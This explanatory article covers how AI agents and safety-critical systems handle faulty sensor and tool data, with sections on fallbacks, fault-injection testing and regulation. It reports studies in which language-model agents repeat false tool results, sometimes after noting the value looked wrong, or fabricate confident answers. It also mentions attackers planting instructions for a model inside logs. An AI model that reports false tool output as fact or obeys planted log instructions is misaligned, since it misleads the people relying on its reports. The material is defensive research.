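Research on software tools includes larger models and shows the opposite error. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are language models that call tools such as a search engine or a calculator. In one experiment, 14 models ran code to solve arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the code's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, much like a scale error in a sensor, and reversed the sign in half the cases.

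On average, the models reported the false result 35.5% of the time (range 4.9% to 60.4%), although they could solve 85% of the problems without the tool. When the sign was unchanged, they accepted about half of the false results even on problems they could solve alone. They were much more likely to accept a false number from the tool than the same number from the user, so they do not always defer to users.

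False web search results misled the models more often, 68% of the time. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the false answer about half the time. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the tool might be wrong, and even wrote the correct value, before reporting the wrong one.

Models notice an error message more reliably than a wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models. The models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials when nothing was wrong. If 100 of 1,000 values were wrong, a model with these rates would flag about 59 of the wrong values and 241 of the correct ones, so about a fifth of its flags would be correct.

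An undetected fault can also lead an agent to invent an answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication, which began when the agent accepted faulty data on first receiving it. All these experiments used software tools, so they don't show how often a model would accept readings from a drifting thermometer, although a plausible wrong number looks the same as text whether it comes from a tool or a sensor.

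### Why "trust the sensor" is no fix

A model that always believed the sensor would score perfectly on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark but fail whenever the sensor was wrong. Which source to believe depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose a sensor is wrong 1% of the time, a user is wrong 5% of the time, their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that the user is wrong is (0.05 × 0.99)/(0.05 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.95), or 84%. If the sensor instead comes from a bad batch and is wrong 20% of the time, there is an 83% chance that the sensor is wrong.

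Such a rule could be dangerous with a faulty FreeStyle Libre sensor, because the model might dismiss the symptoms that should prompt the wearer to do a blood test. People are also the better source on some questions, such as how much pain they are in. A model therefore needs evidence about the particular sensor, or a third measurement, and an engineer has to decide what happens when neither is available.

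### Telemetry that shows what is missing

Data sheets such as those of IEEE 1451 can accompany the readings and supply part of that evidence, including a sensor's range and calibration date. A model also needs information about whether any readings are missing. If last night's log contains no overheating alarm, the pump may have stayed cool, or its thermometer may have been offline.

He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, designed a record format that distinguishes these cases. Each record follows a published template that fixes its fields and units. Changing a unit changes the template's identifier, so a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit can't happen silently. The source numbers its records in sequence and signs them in batches. When an agent asks about a period, software checks the signatures and the numbering and returns one of four labels: complete, truncated, tampered or gap.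 A separately stored copy of the latest sequence number reveals whether someone has deleted the end of the log.

He and Yu tested the format on cloud services with deliberate faults. In 60 queries, agents had to determine whether a service had failed when it was healthy but a neighbouring one was faulty. They wrongly suspected the healthy service 26.7% of the time with ordinary logs, but answered all 60 queries correctly with the new format. When the researchers dropped data in 30 further trials, the software reported a gap in 28 and a truncated log in two.

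The format also separates free text from the main records, because an attacker can plant instructions for the model in a log. Such instructions succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts with plain text logs and in none with the new format.

The designers produced these results themselves, using language models released in 2024 and computer services instead of physical sensors. As with Galileo's authenticated signals, a valid signature doesn't make the content accurate. A thermometer stuck at 20 °C could produce a complete, correctly signed log of wrong temperatures.

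Labelling a source's quality doesn't guarantee that a model will act on the label. In Yang and colleagues' search tests, marking a source as low-reliability reduced every tested model's use of false results, but only partly.

### Keeping checks and arithmetic outside the model

A more dependable approach is to use ordinary code to control which values the model may use. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied databases that ignore part of a request and still report success. Suppose a database lists 120 pumps, 30 of which are overdue for inspection. If the model requests the overdue pumps and the database ignores the word "overdue", it returns all 120. The code around the model then requests the pumps that are not overdue. A working database would return 30 pumps for the first request and 90 for the second,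 which add up to 120. The faulty one returns 120 both times, so the code can detect the error from the total of 240.

The researchers compared several uses of this check on seven openly available models. Without it, 74% of answers were wrong when the database was faulty. Warning the model that the number had failed the check reduced the error rate only to 70.1%. Also letting the model answer "cannot be determined" reduced the average to 18.2%, but individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. When the code withheld the number, 1.7% of answers were wrong. On three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, withholding the number cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. The logs of those runs are private because of company policy.

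The method prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer, so the surrounding system has to work without the value. It also misses faults that leave the totals consistent, such as a 2% error shared by three flow meters.

Sensor fusion can also run in code outside the model. The code would compute the weighted average, run the innovation test, and give the model a result such as "gap 59.4 m, standard deviation 1 m, lidar and radar disagree". The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. Models handled raw sensor numbers badly in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and Dip and colleagues show that a check works better when the model can't overrule it.

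Control engineers draw a similar line. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller acts within milliseconds. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the last target. The controller also limits the effect of a mistake:

change in control signal ≤ L × error in the model's setting

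L is the most the controller's output can change per unit change in that setting. For example, if a heater's power changes by at most 200 W per degree of target temperature, a target that is wrong by 3 °C changes the power by at most 600 W.

This helps only if the model's error is limited. Du and Chan assume that large errors are improbable, but allow that they may be more common than a bell curve predicts. They call their analysis a design template, not a theorem, and say the widespread lack of formal stability proofs is the field's central open problem. Code that rejects any target outside 55–65 °C would set a firm limit on the target, but it wouldn't help if the controller's own thermometer were wrong.

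### Checking a model's claims against physics

In Bahi and Masrur's power-grid simulation, a small language model controls batteries and generators. Each message from the model contains a command, the highest voltage predicted, and the amount of renewable power the command will cut. GridAnchor, their monitor described earlier, calculates both values from the command and compares them with those in the message. If the message looks wrong, GridAnchor replaces doubtful inputs and runs the language model again. If the new command also fails, GridAnchor makes the smallest change to it that should keep voltages within limits.

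In the worst case without protection, an inserted unit or scale error in a command raised the voltage at seven points to as much as 1.067 times its nominal value, above the limit of 1.05, even though every measurement was correct. With GridAnchor, the maximum was 1.043. In 0.36% of time steps, the language model itself misstated how much power its command would cut, and GridAnchor flagged all 18 of these statements.

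Physics was less useful for checking forecasts. GridAnchor flagged only 27% of the forecasting program's own errors in local demand, because demand at one site barely affects the available measurements. At a setting meant to flag 5% of correct claims, it also wrongly flagged 17% of those that appeared alongside a false one.

GridAnchor assumes the meters are accurate apart from ordinary noise. A biased voltmeter could make a true claim look false, or a false one look true. Removing a further 20% of meter readings hardly affected detection, but missing readings are easier to handle than wrong ones. The language model had 0.83 million parameters, almost 5,000 times fewer than the smallest in Zhang and colleagues' study. A larger model may fail in other ways.

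Bahi and Masrur also tested a filter that corrected every unsafe command without trying to detect false claims. It kept all voltages within limits too, but cut 50 MWh of renewable energy over the test days, compared with 32.7 MWh for GridAnchor. In this simulation, the main benefit of detecting false claims was therefore less wasted energy.

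## Acting when the input is doubtful

After a check flags a reading, the system still has to act, because a car keeps moving and a furnace keeps heating while the software works out which sensor is wrong. In the meantime, the system adopts a reduced or safer behaviour, which engineers call a fallback. Choosing a fallback means comparing the harm it could do with the harm a wrong reading could do.

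### When a fallback is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a reading is faulty, C the loss from acting on a faulty reading and F the loss from using the fallback. Carrying on as normal leads to an average loss of p·C. A fallback that prevents the harm completely leads to a loss of F whether or not the reading is faulty, so it is the better choice when p·C > F, which is the same as p > F/C.

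If C is 1,000 and F is 1, this fallback is justified whenever the probability of a fault is above 0.1%. An alarm that is right only 1% of the time, like the one in the earlier base-rate example, is therefore reason enough to use it. Out of 10,000 such alarms, 100 are real, so ignoring them all leads to a total loss of 100,000, while using the fallback every time leads to a loss of 10,000.

Most fallbacks prevent only part of the harm, and some cause much larger losses than others. Suppose slowing down causes a loss of 1 and prevents 60% of the harm, and stopping in the lane causes a loss of 50 and prevents 95%. The table gives the average total loss from each choice.

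| Probability of a fault | Carry on | Slow down | Stop in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.4 | 50 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 50.5 |
| 30% | 300 | 121 | 65 |

Slowing down has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between 0.17% and 14%, and stopping has the lowest above that. A system with only one fallback and one alarm threshold can't make this distinction. The losses also change with the surroundings. For example, stopping in an empty car park might have a loss of 1 instead of 50.

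Designers rarely know these costs precisely, but often they don't need to. If C might be from 1,000 to 10,000 times F, the threshold is between 0.01% and 0.1%, and an alarm with a 1% chance of being right is above that whole range.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that every alarm gets a response, but people start to ignore or switch off alarms that are usually false. Suppose a sensitive check catches 99% of faults, but so many of its alarms are false that operators respond to only one in five. About 20% of faults then get a response. If a stricter check catches 70% of faults and operators respond to nine in ten of its alarms, 63% of faults get a response.

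Automatic fallbacks only partly avoid this problem, because owners can turn off a car's assistance system if it keeps braking for no reason. Triggering fallbacks often can also make each one more dangerous. One unnecessary slowdown may only annoy the driver behind, but ten in a minute could cause a collision.

The rule also treats F as known and modest, but for some fallbacks it is neither. A fallback can kill people if the system uses it in the wrong place or hands control to someone who isn't ready, so each option has its own conditions for use.

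### Holding the last value

The simplest fallback is to keep using the last good reading. This is safe only until the true value could have changed too much:

longest hold = (permitted error − error in the last reading) / fastest possible change

If a tank's controller can tolerate an error of 1 °C, the last reading may be off by 0.4 °C, and the temperature can change by at most 0.02 °C per second, the software can hold that reading for 30 seconds. For a car that can tolerate an error of 2 m, with a last reading that may be off by 1 m and a gap that can change by 10 m/s, the limit is 0.1 seconds, which covers a single missing reading at ten readings a second.

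Holding a sensor's last value without marking it as old is dangerous. If the tank's thermometer fails at 58 °C and the target is 60 °C, the controller keeps heating because the reading never reaches the target. A Kalman filter that receives the same held distance ten times may count it as ten independent readings. If the sensor has 1 m of noise and the filter has no other information, the reported standard deviation then falls to 0.32 m, although the filter still has only one measurement.

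The software should therefore keep the original timestamp, increase the stated error as the value ages, and switch to another fallback at the limit.

### Substituting an estimate

An estimate from other sensors usually stays accurate longer than a held value. If a car's lidar fails, the software can update the last measured distance using the relative speed from the radar. If that speed is off by at most 0.2 m/s, the distance takes at least five seconds to accumulate another metre of error, compared with 0.1 seconds for the held value. But the estimate has to come from a source that doesn't share the fault.

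Software can also try to repair the input. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* lists methods that remove haze, water drops or noise from images, correct their exposure and fill in damaged pixels. These methods work only when the software can identify what is wrong with the image. Filled-in pixels are guesses based on the surrounding pixels, so a pedestrian behind a large damaged patch may still be missing from an image that looks complete. The system should mark for the planner which parts of the image are reconstructed.

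Repairs and backup sensors don't help when the image is accurate but the object is unfamiliar. A second camera would show the same overturned lorry that the network failed to recognise. In some cases the system can give a less specific answer. If a classifier can't determine whether an object is a car or a lorry, it could report "vehicle", which may be enough for the braking software.

### Wider margins, lower speed and less authority

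A system that knows how uncertain its distance estimate is can keep further away from danger when the estimate is less certain. Suppose a car sets its safety margin so that noise should make it overestimate the distance by more than the margin only 1% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the margin is 2.33 standard deviations, which is 1.7 m for a standard deviation of 0.71 m and 5.9 m for a standard deviation of 2.55 m. If the estimate could also have a bias of up to 4 m, the car has to add another 4 m.

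Slowing down helps when a sensor's range shrinks. A car that takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 m to stop from 108 km/h. If fog prevents its camera from detecting a stationary car until it is 40 m away, the moving car can stop in time only from about 60 km/h or less. The software must therefore detect the loss of range and reduce speed before the car reaches an obstacle.

Designers can limit the software's authority to act on a doubtful reading, as Boeing did when it redesigned MCAS after the Lion Air 610 crash. An insulin pump can return to a preset background dose when its glucose readings become doubtful. The software still needs enough authority to handle real emergencies, because a car whose automatic braking is capped to avoid false emergency stops will also brake more weakly when a child runs into the road.

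### Acting on the most dangerous plausible state

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) developed a more formal way to widen margins. Their method estimates which true situations could have produced the network's output, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. For example, if the network reports a gap of 30 m and the true gap could be anything from 22 to 33 m, the controller acts as though the gap were 22 m.

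The safety guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- With perfect perception, the controller can always keep the car within a set of safe states.
- The set of possible situations always contains the true one.
- Any action that is safe in a more dangerous situation is also safe in a less dangerous one.

If the car starts in a safe state, the true situation is in the set, so the method picks a situation at least as dangerous as the true one. An action that keeps the car safe in the picked situation therefore keeps it safe in the true one, and the same argument applies at the next step.

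The assumption about actions is natural for braking, because braking hard enough for a gap of 22 m is also enough for 30 m. It is harder to satisfy for steering. If the car could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge takes it towards the other.

Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. They combined three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers into 54 scenarios. To learn the set of possible situations, they trained a Bayesian neural network on about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states. Because the network's weights are random, running it repeatedly on the same perceived state gives a range of possible true states.

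The car was safe in all 54 scenarios with perfect perception, but with the learned perception it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73%. The car took an average of 2.8% longer to finish the corrected scenarios than with perfect perception, so it wasn't staying safe by crawling or stopping.

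In the 12 remaining failures, the set did not always contain the true state, so the guarantee did not apply. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If misses were independent, the chance of 20 steps without a miss would be 16%. Misses probably cluster, and not every miss causes a crash, but the guarantee requires the set to contain the true state at every step, so with this network it provides little assurance for a whole journey.

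The results also depended heavily on the controller. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third. A team that tested only the best of the three could have concluded that the method always works. The experiment covered bad weather in a simulator, and the training data came from the same simulator. A camera that had turned on its mount could produce errors that the network had not learned to include in its set.

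### Switching to a simpler controller

A system can also run normally under a complex controller and switch to a simple one when a monitor detects danger. Engineers can analyse the simple controller thoroughly because it does little. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes a version called the neural simplex architecture, in which the complex controller is a neural network.

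The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose the simple controller only brakes, at 6 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s then needs 33 m to stop. If the monitor decides ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 m before the switch, so the gap must be at least 35 m when the monitor decides. If the measured gap could be 3 m too long, the monitor has to switch at a measured gap of 38 m.

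This design protects against bad decisions by the neural network, but not necessarily against bad sensor data. If both controllers and the monitor get the gap from the same camera, and the camera overestimates it by 20 m, the monitor switches too late and the simple controller brakes too late. The simple controller therefore needs an input that the fault hasn't affected, such as a radar distance or a bumper switch.

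Such an input is often unavailable. According to the survey, simple controllers for many vision-based systems are hard to design without using machine learning to interpret the surroundings. These systems often default to emergency braking or handing control to a person. Braking may be unsafe on a motorway, and a handover is hazardous when the person has to react quickly.

The system also needs a rule for switching back. If it returns to the complex controller as soon as the alarm stops, an intermittent fault can make it switch back and forth. Requiring a period of consistent readings first avoids this, but keeps the system in the reduced mode for longer.

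### Stopping

Stopping suits a machine that is safe when it stands still. Researchers at the University of Magdeburg in Germany tested this on an EasyMile EZ10, a driverless shuttle with eight lidars and two cameras. Their software, described in heise online's *Autonomous vehicles*, estimates how reliable the sensor data are as well as what they show, and reacts automatically when the quality falls below a threshold.

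In tests at the university's site, the software detected interference from fog, rain and snow. It partly corrected the data in moderate rain or snow. When it couldn't fully correct the data, mainly in heavy rain or snow, it was supposed to bring the shuttle to a controlled stop. Christoph Steup, the project leader, said this worked quite reliably and that the system tended to be too cautious rather than too risky.

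The account doesn't report how many trials, missed faults or unnecessary stops there were, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often. The team had also implemented only part of its concept in software. The account covers only bad weather, so it doesn't show whether the shuttle would stop if its lidar had a steady 2 m bias.

A shuttle on a test site is also a favourable case for stopping. At 15 km/h, a vehicle that brakes gently at 2 m/s² stops within 4.3 m. From 108 km/h, the same braking takes 225 m and leaves the vehicle stationary in fast traffic. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal rear-end crash into a Tesla that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, weeks after a similar death in Florida. Whatever made the cars stop, these crashes show that it is dangerous to be stationary on such a road. A better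 fallback there is to keep moving slowly and leave the traffic lane, but that requires enough working sensors to find a safe place.

### Handing over to a pilot

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. These tubes measure air pressure, which the computers use to calculate airspeed. According to BEA's final report (2012), the computers detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, disconnected the autopilot and then the automatic thrust, and switched to a control mode without the usual stall protection.

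The two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, while the captain was resting. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Valid airspeeds returned after about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

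The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to set a known pitch and thrust, but the crew did not apply it. BEA found that the co-pilots had not trained for it at high altitude. BEA thought one of the contributing factors was the lack of a clear cockpit display of the inconsistency the computers had found. The fallback therefore depended on two surprised people diagnosing a fault the software had already detected, and then carrying out a procedure they had not practised in those conditions.

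A validity check added to the confusion. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The aircraft was stalled so deeply that its measured speed fell below this threshold. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again. Rejecting an input can therefore disable an alarm when people need it, and they may mistake the silence for an improvement. The display should have distinguished "no stall" from "stall warning unavailable".

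Pilots can keep control after this kind of handover, as crews did in earlier losses of airspeed that BEA examined on similar aircraft. The accident shows that the outcome depends heavily on training and on what the crew can see. Level flight at a known weight and altitude needs nearly constant pitch and thrust, so a simple automatic controller could conceivably have held both for the minute without airspeed readings, using sensors that the ice had not affected.

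### Handing over to a driver

Drivers usually have much less time to react than airline pilots. At 108 km/h, a driver who takes five seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking travels 150 m in that time, so an alert one second before impact comes far too late.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) gives drivers enough warning. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must supervise it at all times. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. If that software misses the problem, the driver may not realize they need to take over.

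NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that six further crashes are under examination.

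These are the agency's observations about individual crashes, and it has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect. In March 2026, it wrote that the data "raise concerns" and upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, still calls the problem an "alleged defect".

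Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes, which suggests that it would have made no difference to the other six. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

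In its July letter, NHTSA also asked about the trade-off between missed faults and nuisance alarms. In 2024, Tesla had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond. It also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes had made the software miss more real problems. The questions don't establish that Tesla weakened the alert to avoid annoying drivers, or that a red alert with a chime would have prevented any of the crashes.

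The nine crashes can't show how often the warning fails, because they leave out every case in which a driver got an alert in time. They may also leave out some failures. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

More useful evidence would be the time from the first appearance of glare or fog to its detection, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to the moment FSD disengages. NHTSA asked Tesla to provide these times, and counts of correct and false detections, by 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and reported no outcome.

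## Testing and regulation

NHTSA is asking how quickly Tesla's cars detect a blinded camera, but only after crashes have occurred. Developers can measure the same delay before release through fault injection, deliberately corrupting a system's inputs and recording how it responds. These tests can reveal a dangerous response to a fault, but not how often the fault will occur. Several standards and laws call for developers to provide evidence that their systems can cope with faults. Compliance with many of them is voluntary, and the main European requirements do not apply yet.

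### A fault-injection test, step by step

Engineers start by listing faults, often using failure mode and effects analysis, in which they work out how each part of the system could fail and what would follow. For each fault, they choose a severity, a starting time and a duration. Timing matters because a half-second camera freeze that does no harm on an empty road could be fatal when a child steps out.

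Next, testers run the whole system under the same conditions with and without the fault. If the car leaves its lane only when the fault is present, the fault is the likely cause. If the simulator has random elements, testers have to repeat both runs many times.

Detection accuracy alone is a poor way to judge the test results. Suppose two monitors each detect 95% of frozen cameras, one after 0.3 seconds and the other after 3 seconds. At 108 km/h, the car travels 9 m before the faster monitor raises an alarm and 90 m before the slower one does. Engineers therefore also record the time from detection to fallback, the closest approach to other objects, and any collisions. They count false alarms in the fault-free runs as well, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would detect every fault.

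The list should include common-cause faults, such as an error in a shared clock, and temporary faults, to test whether the system returns to normal safely.

### Where to insert the fault

The toolkit that accompanies Possenti and colleagues' review has 94 routines for corrupting recorded sensor data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Faults that vary in strength have four levels, from mild to extreme. The lidar fog routine, for example, multiplies the strength of a return from distance r by e^(−2σr), where σ sets how strongly the air weakens light, and deletes returns from beyond 3.912/σ. If σ is 0.039 per metre, a return from 50 m keeps 2% of its strength, and the routine deletes everything beyond about 100 m.

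Users of the toolkit can schedule faults in bursts or make a slow fault, such as an ageing laser, worsen from mild to extreme. The toolkit labels every corrupted frame with its fault, so engineers can measure how long a monitor takes to detect it. But the recorded frames don't change with the car's actions. If corrupted data make the software brake, the next frame still shows the view from a car that didn't brake. The toolkit is therefore suited to testing detectors but not to counting crashes. Nobody has calibrated its severity levels against damaged sensors, so Possenti and colleagues advise treating results as evidence of sensitivity rather than as safety figures.

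In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) inserted camera and lidar faults while Baidu's Apollo software drove a simulated car. Their tool, FADE, has 16 camera fault models. To simulate a raindrop streak on the lens, it replaces each pixel under the streak with a mix of the original brightness and random noise. If the streak is 70% transparent, the original brightness is 200 and the noise is 10, the new brightness is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 10 = 143. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most promising settings from earlier runs, searches for faults that make the car drive unsafely. FADE also runs the same scenario without the fault, to exclude unsafe driving that would have happened anyway.

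Faults can also arise inside the computer. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) corrupted processor states and the outputs of software modules in driving systems from Nvidia and Baidu. They listed 98,400 possible faults, which would have taken 615 days to simulate. Their tool, DriveFI, instead predicted which faults would leave the car without enough room to stop, using a probabilistic model of how a wrong value spreads through the software. It selected 561 faults in less than four hours, and 460 of those proved hazardous. The hazards occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one, a false throttle command caused a crash when another car cut in and left 2 m to spare.

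By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the search method. At least 460 of the 98,400 listed faults, or 0.47%, were hazardous, so 5,000 random draws from that list should have included about 23 hazardous faults. The random tests included single-bit processor errors, which rarely affected the car. Jha and colleagues explain that the software recalculates its outputs 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief error usually disappears before it reaches the controls. Recalculation does not correct the error from a camera that has turned on its mount, because every new frame contains the same error.

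### Corrupting what the car perceives

A more general approach bypasses the sensors and alters the list of objects that the perception software passes to the controller. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had right of way. The odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high in the 9,661 runs with error injection switched on as in the 8,695 baseline runs. The table gives the odds ratio for each type of error.

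| Injected error | Odds of a collision relative to baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real vehicle missing | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
| Part of the view blocked | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
| Non-existent vehicle added | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| Information delayed | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| Distances wrong | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

The effects of individual errors varied widely around these averages. Rotating the perceived positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but rotating them by 25° to the left had no significant effect, probably because of the direction of the traffic. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, while a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect. A team that tested only the leftward rotation or the shorter delay could have concluded that such errors were harmless.

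Nascimento and colleagues also report that injection reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 m to 7.02 m, and they interpret this as a loss of safety margin. The injected errors cannot explain all of this reduction. In about half the injection runs, the software decided only once, at the start, whether to apply an error, and the probability of applying one was between 1% and 50%. Only about 18% of those runs should have contained an error, yet the average closest distance across all of them was 1.73 m shorter than the baseline. If the error-free runs matched the baseline, the runs with errors would have had to come an average of 1.73/0.182 = 9.5 m closer, which is more than the entire baseline distance of 8.62 m.

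Some other difference between the two sets of runs must therefore have contributed. The collision results look more reliable, because the odds of a collision rose with the probability of an error, from no significant change at 1% and 5% to 8.53 times the baseline at 50%. But they come from one intersection and a deliberately simple controller.

### What simulation cannot establish

Tian and colleagues checked their simulated results on a real vehicle running Apollo, where more than 60% of the safety violations they had found also occurred. This is useful evidence that the simulated faults were realistic, although a substantial minority of the violations did not reappear. The check can't reveal real failures that the simulation missed.

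The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how a model's performance can drop when it moves from simulated to real data. It also explains that engineers can't avoid this problem with a mathematical proof, because nobody can write a precise rule for which pixels make up a car, and the available proof methods cover only narrow kinds of image change and do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing, even though no test set can include every combination of camera image and lidar scan.

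The component that decides whether conditions are suitable for driving also needs testing. A system designed for motorways in good weather may use its camera to check for fog. The National Academies point out that this check will make its own mistakes if it depends on machine learning. A fault such as a dirty lens could then degrade both the car's view and its ability to detect that it should not be driving.

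Simulation also can't show how often a fault occurs or reveal one that nobody thought to include. Engineers have to find both from repair records, returned parts and incidents on the road.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, which gives the bound of 3/n used earlier for sensor comparisons. If one failure occurs in the n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

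For the most safety-critical functions in a car, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating such a rate by driving alone would take 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would need 34 years.

Fault injection reduces the work by separating two questions:

rate of harm = rate of the fault × probability that the fault causes harm

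Suppose a camera mount shifts once in 10,000 hours, and engineers inject that fault in 3,000 independent scenarios without causing harm. At 95% confidence, the probability of harm per fault is then below 0.1%, and the rate of harm from this fault is below one in 10 million hours. Showing the same thing by driving alone would have required 30 million hours. But if mounts actually shift ten times as often, the rate of harm could be ten times as high.

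The calculation also assumes that the trials represent the faults and situations the car will meet. Jha and colleagues' 5,000 random injections give an upper bound of 0.06% for that mixture of faults, yet the targeted search found 460 hazards.

### Who must show what

Standards describe the evidence a developer should produce, but they are voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires them. Official guidance is usually not binding either. The table compares the main documents for cars, medical devices and industrial plants.

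| Document | What it asks for | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Evidence that malfunctions in a car's electronics do not create unreasonable risk | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 21448 | Evidence that a car is safe when working sensors are inadequate to the conditions | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Evidence that AI components in road vehicles are safe, including the data used to build them | Voluntary specification |
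| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems | Binding law, not yet applicable |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued as a draft in January 2025 | A description of the device's data, testing and monitoring | Not binding |
| CISA and partner agencies' guidance on AI in operational technology, December 2025 | Risk assessment, human oversight and fail-safe design | Not binding |

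A carmaker needs the first two standards because some faults, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, fall partly under each. Under ISO 26262, fault injection is a common way to show what share of dangerous faults a safety mechanism catches.

A neural network can also make a dangerous mistake when every sensor is working and the weather is clear. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the two older standards to such components. It covers selecting training data, arguing that a model is safe enough, and monitoring the model after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish before there is agreement on a full standard.

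Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act does not set a maximum error or specify which faults to inject during testing.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in electricity or water supply, and the later one applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. As adopted in 2024, the Act left cars and aircraft to their own legislation, so Article 15 does not directly bind carmakers.

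In the United States, the FDA's draft guidance recommends that manufacturers describe an AI-enabled device's inputs, explain how they collected the training and test data, and plan how to monitor performance after release. The guidance is nonbinding, but manufacturers must usually get the agency's authorisation before selling such a device. They must also follow its quality-system regulation, which since February 2026 has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for medical-device manufacturers.

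CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote voluntary guidance with Australian, British, Canadian, German, Dutch and New Zealand agencies on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as a refinery's pumps. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to ensure that a plant can continue safely if the AI fails. They also warn against relying on language models for safety decisions.

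### Evidence from design to retirement

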